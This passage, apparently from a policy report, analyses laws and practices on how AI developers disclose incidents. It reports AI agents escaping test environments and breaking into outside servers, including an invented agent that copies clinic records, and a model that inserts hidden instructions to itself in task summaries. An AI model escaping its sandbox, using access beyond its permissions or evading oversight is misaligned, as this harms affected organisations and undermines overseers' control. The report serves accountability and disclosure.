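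The Commission's view also appears in the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had good reason to report the break-in however a court might interpret the Act's definition.

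The disagreement over whether the Act covers models still in testing may matter less here, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

OpenAI deserves more credit for its report if the law did not require it, because voluntary reporting is better evidence of candour than obeying a clear legal requirement. But when the law is unclear, a cautious company will often report anyway to avoid a later dispute over whether it had to. OpenAI also told the Commission about the break-in before 21 July, and the Commission's power to fine developers began only on 2 August.

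### Bans on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the law calls large developers, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same rules. The ban covers statements to any audience, whether in a blog post or a letter to an official. Because it includes misleading statements, it could also cover paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

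The duty not to mislead doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it covers only certain subjects. Both limits could matter for OpenAI's post of 21 July, which called its test environment highly isolated without mentioning the 5 July compromise. To treat this as a violation, California's attorney general would first have to show that the description concerned the management of catastrophic risk and not just the security of one test. OpenAI could then argue that its writers acted in good faith because they didn't know about the earlier compromise or didn't understand its importance.

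The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, but it may favour companies with poor internal communication, because a writer who has never heard of the 5 July incident can leave it out in good faith. The statement must also be reasonable, which limits this defence. An attorney general could argue that it is unreasonable to describe a test environment to the public without first asking the security team about it.

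Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and the law fines only large developers. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for such companies. OpenAI, for example, was spending that much every two days searching its records for other intrusions. Legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

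Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois comes closest to meeting this criticism. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, give it the unredacted versions of their published documents and publish a redacted copy of its report. The auditor could therefore compare what a company published with what it withheld.

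The EU's sanctions for misleading answers are far heavier. According to Mondaq, the maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover also applies to a developer that ignores a formal request for information or answers it misleadingly or incompletely. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay up to €600 million. A developer can break the rule by leaving something out, even if everything it wrote was true. But officials have to know enough to ask. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes an anonymous channel through which a developer's staff can give the AI Office that information.

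### Redactions and changes to safety frameworks

SB 53 also lets large developers redact the safety frameworks and model reports they must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of any redaction and justify it as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers know that something is missing and roughly why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

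However, the redaction rule covers only documents that the law requires. A developer that voluntarily writes a blog post about an incident can leave out a fact without saying that it did so.

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This should stop a company from quietly replacing one version with another, as Meta did when it deleted the words "match or". It is less clear whether it will prevent the silent revisions that Zhu counted, where developers published an account of their changes but left some out. The law doesn't define a material change or require an itemised list of changes, so a company could justify a revision in general terms without mentioning that it weakened a promise.

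Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found 13 material changes in it that the company hadn't announced. This doesn't show that Microsoft broke the law, because Zhu used his own test of materiality and the duty applies to Microsoft only if it has begun training a model above the computing threshold. In a case like this, the attorney general would have to decide whether "a justification for that modification" means a reason for each material change, which many recent revisions would fail to provide, or one general explanation for the whole revision, which most would provide.

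### What companies may tell investors

US securities law has older and more developed rules on misleading statements. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids a company to misstate a material fact or to omit one needed to keep its statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates this rule only if it makes something the company said misleading.

Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored fuel oil. It hadn't told investors that an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for one of the fuels it stored. When it later announced that customers were leaving, its share price fell by about 41%, and the investment firm Moab Partners sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the risk. The court ruled unanimously that failing to make a required disclosure isn't enough for an investor to sue under the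 part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The investor must also identify something the company said that the omission made misleading.

The court illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

A developer that doesn't tell investors about a break-in has only stayed silent, but if it tells them its test environments are secure while knowing that agents have just broken out of one, it has told a half-truth. An investor who sued would still have to prove that the fact was material, that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the investor lost money as a result. The rule against half-truths also applies to private companies' share sales, so it covered what OpenAI and Anthropic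 told investors in their funding rounds.

*Macquarie* leaves some duties to disclose intact. The SEC can still act against a company that omits information its rules require, and a separate law lets investors sue if a registration statement, the document behind a stock market listing, omits a required fact. Anthropic will therefore face a stricter standard for its prospectus than for an ordinary statement to investors. If the prospectus omitted a material incident that the rules required it to include, investors who bought the shares could sue without pointing to a misleading sentence.

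Merken and Scarcella explain that listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule is mainly about threats to a company's own systems, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into somebody else's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but three intrusions by its Gemini model could easily be immaterial to a company so large. If so, Google's nearly two months of public silence would not have broken this rule.

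Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") is the clearest example of an equal-access duty. If a listed company gives material non-public information to market professionals, such as analysts or fund managers, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also make that information public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was accidental. The rule doesn't apply to information given to people who have agreed to keep it confidential or who already owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers.

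The regulation covers companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It didn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic at the time of the July intrusions, because neither was listed, but it will cover Anthropic once its registration takes effect. The regulation still allows a listed developer to tell an affected organisation or a regulator more than it tells the public, as long as it doesn't selectively disclose the information to people likely to trade on it.

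### Mismatches that remain lawful

Accounts of an incident written for different audiences can differ in many ways without breaking any of these rules. The table shows the usual legal position in the US, but a contract or a data-protection law could change it in a particular case.

| Difference between versions | Usually lawful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The public gets plainer words or a different order of facts | Yes | No rule requires identical accounts |
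| A regulator gets a full report and the public gets nothing | Yes | State laws keep the reports confidential |
| An affected organisation learns of a software flaw that the public doesn't | Yes | Regulation FD protects investors, not the public in general |
| A private developer tells only its investors about an earlier escape | Yes | Regulation FD doesn't apply to it |
| A listed developer tells only selected investors about a material delay | No | Regulation FD requires it to tell everyone |
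| A true sentence gives investors a false impression about a material fact | No, if the company knew or was reckless | Rule 10b-5 forbids half-truths |
| A true sentence gives users a false impression about safety | Often not | The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices |

The invented company Larkspur shows how uneven this protection is. In its letter to investors, it mentioned an earlier escape in February and a three-month product delay, but it left both out of its other two accounts. If Larkspur were listed and the delay were material, Regulation FD would require it to make the delay public. The simplest way would be to publish the whole letter, which would also let Moorgate, the clinic operator whose records the agent copied, read about the February escape. If Larkspur were private, it could lawfully share the letter only with its investors, even though Moorgate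 would have the same need to know.

Larkspur's public post, which mentioned the alarm but not that nobody read it for six days, is harder to judge. If investors relied on the post and the delay was material, the omission could make the post a half-truth under Rule 10b-5. SB 53 would apply only if Larkspur were a frontier developer and the statement about the alarm concerned catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission might act if the post misled customers about the company's safeguards, since Merken and Scarcella note that it can pursue companies for such inaccurate claims. Readers who were neither investors nor customers would have little protection, even though the post had misled them in the same way.

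### Changes under way in December 2026

New York's reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026), and Fischer and Presta expect Illinois's law to start at about the same time. Neither will widen the definition of an incident. California must review its law every year, but the required review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not which events count as critical incidents. On 18 November the state published broader recommendations, which include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

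Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that bipartisan federal bills would require incident reports and independent audits, but that none has become law. The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures, including a White House accord in which six companies promised internal controls and audits.

Australia's government was still considering a compulsory reporting rule when OpenAI testified there in October. Copying California's law wouldn't prevent another case like the Medicare one, because the intrusion would fall below the law's reporting threshold and any report would go to a regulator, not the affected organisation. Services Australia needed a rule that covers unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt and requires the developer to tell the affected organisation directly within days.

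## Practices that keep several versions consistent

Some of the mismatches that the law permits probably begin as poor record-keeping. Whoever wrote OpenAI's post of 21 July may never have heard of the message board their colleagues had found, and the company's two statements about the Medicare intrusion were inconsistent about credentials. Good intentions wouldn't have prevented either problem, so a developer also needs a routine for writing its accounts. The one described here has six steps. Companies already follow parts of it, but nobody appears to have tested the whole.

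| Step | What goes wrong without it | Use and evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep one dated master record | Writers miss what their colleagues know | OpenAI has a manager keep records of the software flaws it reports; no published results |
| 2. Fix the facts that every version carries | Each audience is missing something different | OpenAI's new procedure covers most of them; no test on readers |
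| 3. Derive every version from the record | Versions drift apart | Only proposed |
| 4. Link the versions | Readers mistake a summary for the whole account | Common; some readers asked for it in a small study of news disclosures |
| 5. Log corrections and list policy changes | Readers rely on old facts or miss weakened promises | Common but incomplete, as Zhu measured |
| 6. Let an outsider compare the versions | Nobody notices a fact missing from all of them | METR has read the unredacted text of a risk report; apparently untried for a full set of incident accounts |

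### One dated master record

A master record is a company's dated internal account of an incident, and the source of everything it tells outsiders about that incident. A list of numbered facts works better than a narrative, because staff can add, correct or release one fact without rewriting the others. Each entry includes the evidence for the fact and three dates: when it happened, when somebody at the company first knew it, and when each audience heard it.

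The dates on which an incident happened, was discovered and was reported are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, introduced six reports about behaviour the company had observed "in the last six months". Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, noted that the earliest incident happened the previous October. Both statements can be true, because an incident can be discovered months after it happens. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026 that a model had uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* said that OpenAI had released the reports over the past six months, although all six came out on 16 September. The word "discovered" in OpenAI's introduction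 would probably have prevented the confusion.

Somebody also needs to be responsible for the record. Under OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, a security programme manager coordinates disclosures, keeps the records and deals with the software's maker. When a security engineer finds a flaw, a second engineer reviews the disclosure. OpenAI's preferred channels include the maker's security inbox, which may partly explain why it reported the Medicare intrusion by emailing a security inbox. When a company's own model breaks into a system, the person responsible needs wider authority to get facts from the security, legal and government relations teams and tell each team what the others have already said.

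For Larkspur, the invented developer whose agent entered a server at the clinic operator Moorgate, the record on 12 May might look like this.

| Fact | When it happened | When staff knew | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent left its test environment and entered a Moorgate server | 4 May | 10 May | Everyone, but only regulators get Moorgate's name |
| 2. Its access ended | 10 May | 10 May | Everyone |
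| 3. It opened 2,000 records and copied 40 | 4 to 10 May | By 12 May | Everyone |
| 4. Larkspur found no sign that anyone else saw the copies | Search up to 12 May | By 12 May | Everyone |
| 5. An alarm went off and nobody read it | 4 to 10 May | 10 May | Everyone |
| 6. The agent used a flaw in a file-transfer program | 4 May | By 12 May | Moorgate and the program's maker at once; everyone after a fix or 90 days |
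| 7. Another agent had escaped from the same environment | February | By 12 May | Everyone |
| 8. Larkspur stopped such tests and expects a three-month product delay | By 12 May | By 12 May | Everyone gets the first half; investors get both |

If Larkspur's writers had filled in the third column before writing the public post, they would have seen that the alarm went off six days before anybody knew about it. A larger company would also need to record who knew each fact.

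Staff should add entries to the record without overwriting old ones, but an outsider may still suspect that somebody rewrote it later. Zhu dealt with a similar problem in his collection of safety frameworks by storing a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character produces a different hash. Larkspur could publish the hash of its record on 12 May without revealing the contents. An auditor who received that version a year later could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had edited it. This wouldn't prove that the record was true or complete when Larkspur wrote it, and using hashes for incident records is only an idea.

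Lawyers may object that a candid record will become evidence in a lawsuit. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues list legal liability among the obstacles to reporting, and warn that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. They propose safe harbours, which protect a company from liability arising from its own reports, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In the meantime, Larkspur could keep speculation about blame out of the record, but it will need the facts anyway because Moorgate and any regulator will ask for them.

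### Facts that every version carries

Each version should state what happened, when the company found out, who was affected, what caused the incident, what remains uncertain, and what the company is withholding and why. The company should settle on this list before any incident occurs, when nobody knows which item will be embarrassing.

OpenAI's September procedure comes fairly close to keeping different versions of an incident consistent. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* adds that each published report will describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next.

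The six reports show why withheld facts need their own entry. According to CNA, OpenAI cautioned that the reports were an initial set and did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its procedure covers. Readers could therefore tell that there were other cases, but not that one was the Medicare intrusion or when OpenAI would publish it.

With all six items included, Larkspur's public post could read:

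"On 4 May, during a test, one of our agents left its test environment and entered an outside organisation's server, where it had access until 10 May. An alarm went off on 4 May, but nobody read it until 10 May. The agent entered the server through a flaw in another company's software. It opened 2,000 records and copied 40, and we have found no sign that anyone else saw the copies. Another agent escaped from the same environment in February, and we believe it did not reach any outside organisation. We do not yet know how either agent got out of the test environment. We are withholding the affected organisation's name at its request. We will name the software when a fix is available, or on 10 August at the latest. We have stopped all tests of this kind."

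The post is more than twice as long as the original but still takes under a minute to read. Writing it also shows that none of the eight facts explains how an agent could leave the test environment. A writer with no heading for causes could easily have missed that.

With fixed headings, a legal team may fill in the same safe sentences every time, as companies often do in securities filings. The list therefore specifies which facts to report but not how to word them. Writers can check for boilerplate by asking whether a sentence would be just as true of a different incident. For example, "We take security very seriously" could describe any incident, unlike "nobody read it until 10 May", which is specific to this one.

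OpenAI cautioned that its reports described individual instances and did not indicate how often misalignment occurs. That was accurate but general, and it would be more informative to give the number of cases found and the total checked. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 task summaries into which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, but readers can't judge how common this was without knowing how many summaries the company checked. The UK's AI Security Institute gave both figures when it reported 10 runs out of 122.

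### OpenAI's criteria and deadlines

A master record doesn't settle which incidents a company must publish or how soon. OpenAI admitted in September that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro. It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had put them in a new model's system card. It had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after other people reported them.

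The new procedure covers misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Under the main criteria, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*, OpenAI aims to publish three kinds of incident: new ways in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with each other or evade oversight; failures that cast doubt on a safeguard or training method; and behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment". Hürriyet Daily News notes that an incident can qualify without having caused harm or being part of a wider pattern.

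The criterion about published claims is the most useful for consistency, because it requires staff to compare an incident with what the company has told the public. It would be stronger if it covered every public statement. OpenAI's description of its test environment as highly isolated appeared in a blog post, so the criterion might not have applied to it.

Limiting disclosure to "new" kinds of misbehaviour is a weakness because a company can then leave out repeat cases of known kinds, so readers learn what models can do but not how often they do it. OpenAI, for example, said it kept quiet about its agents' use of a German wiki partly because the episode resembled behaviour it had already reported.

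Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally involving third parties | No fixed date |

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. OpenAI employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take the matter to the company's senior leaders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

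The discovery dates in Financial Express give a baseline for judging the targets. OpenAI published the first six reports on 16 September, 38 days after it discovered the most recent case that the newspaper dates, 69 days after the next and 114 days after the cases it discovered on 25 May. Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, so meeting the targets could be a large improvement, depending on when the period starts. Counting from the day an employee flags a case would be a much firmer promise than counting from the day investigators decide it is ready. Outsiders can check OpenAI's performance if every report gives the dates of discovery, flagging and publication.

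However, the procedure has no fixed date for the cases that affect other people most. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone to the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Australian official asked whether the new deadlines applied to the Medicare intrusion. Probably neither did, because that case would presumably have gone to the slowest track too.

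A complicated investigation is a good reason to delay publication, but there should be a separate, shorter deadline for notifying the affected organisation. OpenAI later notified the New South Wales government of an intrusion within 48 hours, so such a deadline is feasible at least sometimes.

Early notices will contain gaps and mistakes, mostly about causes. On 10 May, Larkspur could have written to Moorgate: "An alarm shows that one of our test agents entered your appointments server on 4 May. Its access has now ended. We do not yet know how it got in or which records it opened." The fuller message of 12 May would then have added to this notice without contradicting it. OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face attack needed correcting because it stated the motive with too much certainty.

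Kwon's view that partial notice is better than delay therefore seems right for affected organisations. The effect of partial notice on credibility with the public is less clear, because nobody seems to have compared readers' reactions to an early account that carries a marked correction with their reactions to a later account that was right the first time.

### Different detail for different recipients

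Once a company has fixed the common facts, it can decide who needs more. Kolt and colleagues propose dividing safety information into three categories.

| Information | Governments | Participating developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| How a developer builds and uses its models, such as training methods, hardware and planned applications | Yes | No |
| Risks and harms, including incidents, near misses and test results | Yes | Yes |
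| Safeguards and internal procedures, including cases where they failed | Yes | Yes |

A report to other developers would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's design, training methods and data. Only developers that contribute reports of their own would receive these reports. Developers could also send different material to different government bodies, for example giving information about dangerous biological capabilities only to an agency that can protect it.

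This arrangement protects commercial secrets without hiding the incident itself, although some safety information is also commercially sensitive. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for aligning a model is both a safeguard and part of how the developer built it. Because only contributors receive reports, a developer that shares nothing would not be warned even if its test environment had the same fault.

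One proposal is to remove a developer's name from some reports to other companies and outside experts, while giving governments the full version. Anonymity could make developers more willing to report a near miss that nobody else has noticed. It would do little after a public incident, because details of the test would often identify the company, a problem also noted in the proposal.

The proposal has a larger gap for an incident like Larkspur's, because its recipients include neither affected organisations nor the general public. Larkspur could follow it exactly without telling Moorgate anything. Moorgate should get every fact in the record, including the February escape, except the expected product delay. It also needs the technical traces that would let it search its own logs. The program's maker needs to know about the flaw, but not how many patients' records the agent opened.

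Organisations usually keep technical detail from the public for fear of helping attackers, but withholding too much can leave defenders and outside specialists without information they need. Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code described the stages of the group's campaign and how much of the work the model had done. Security researchers complained that it included no usable indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or hashes of malicious files that defenders can search for in their own systems. Without them, other organisations couldn't easily check whether the group had attacked them too, and specialists had little to test Anthropic's account against.

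Anthropic also stated that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so it may have shared such traces privately. It could have answered part of the complaint with a sentence in the public report on what it was withholding, who had it and how other defenders could ask for it. Many indicators would help defenders see where to look without showing anyone how to carry out the attack. But publishing them warns the attackers to change their methods, so a company may reasonably give them to defenders first.

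### Links and visible corrections

Readers can compare versions only if they know that other versions exist. Larkspur's post should link to its technical report, and the report should link back. Larkspur can't link to a confidential message, but it can mention that Moorgate and a regulator have received fuller accounts.

Anthropic's announcement of the espionage campaign is a good example of a visible correction. The original text said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a dated note that gave both wordings and mentioned a new link to the full report. The difference was large, since even 1,000 requests per second would amount to more than 86 million a day. Anyone who returned to the page could see what had changed, but readers who didn't return, or who had seen the figure in a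 news story, would not have known.

A master record helps a company reach those readers because it shows which versions contain each fact. Suppose that on 20 May Larkspur finds that its agent copied 60 records, not 40. The company looks up fact 3, sees that Moorgate, the public and investors received the old figure, and sends each of them the same correction: "We reported on 12 May that the agent copied 40 records. On 20 May we found 20 more in a folder we had not searched." This gives the date of the discovery and the reason for the mistake, whereas OpenAI's updates in July gave only the date of publication.

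Safety frameworks need the same treatment to prevent silent revisions. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft said it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework. Under Zhu's proposal, it would instead write, "We will review this framework at least every 12 months. Previously, we promised to do so every six months. This is weaker."

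A redline, or marked-up copy, shows changes that a summary misses, but it can make an important change hard to find among trivial ones. In the Anthropic revision that Zhu checked, the redline did not show whether two of the five material changes made the commitment stronger or weaker. It is therefore better to publish a redline with a list of the material changes.

Old versions also need to stay online. Anthropic keeps an itemised list of changes across four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document about meeting legal requirements. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

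A complete list of changes is still mostly a proposal. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but a developer could satisfy this with a general remark. The same may be true of California's rule on justifications. Zhu found no sign that California's rule had made developers' accounts more complete. On his strict measure, developers failed to fully announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the rule took effect and 67% in the five after, but eight revisions are too few to establish a trend. Companies that sign the Code must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the office could already compare the versions itself.

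### An outside comparison

A company that checks its own versions may overlook a fact missing from all of them, or prefer to leave it out. An outside reviewer can help, as METR did with Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report. In the report, Anthropic assessed whether its models might act against human interests in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic redacted some passages from the public version. METR read the unredacted text and published a review in which it agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

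The public still couldn't read the redacted passages, but no longer had to rely entirely on Anthropic's judgement that the published version was fair. California's law requires a written justification for redactions. A reviewer can go further by judging whether the hidden text would change a reader's mind.

The review concerned an argument about future risk. After an incident, a reviewer who compares only the finished documents can find contradictions between them but can't tell whether the master record omits a fact. Larkspur's reviewer would therefore need the master record, every version Larkspur sent, and a reviewer-chosen sample of the agent's logs. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrower and excluded OpenAI's response.

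The reviewer could begin with the three questions about truth, readers' answers and readers' decisions, which exposed the faults in Larkspur's original accounts. Larkspur would need to agree in advance to let the reviewer publish the findings without its approval.

Language models could do some of the comparison cheaply, although Zhu's experience suggests that they are better at finding missing items than at judging vague ones. On a sample of changes to safety frameworks, two models agreed with him 94% of the time on whether a developer had mentioned a change, but only 76% when they also had to decide whether the mention was clear enough. A model might reliably detect that Larkspur's investors never received fact 5, the unread alarm, but a person should decide whether "an alarm the same day" gives readers an accurate impression.
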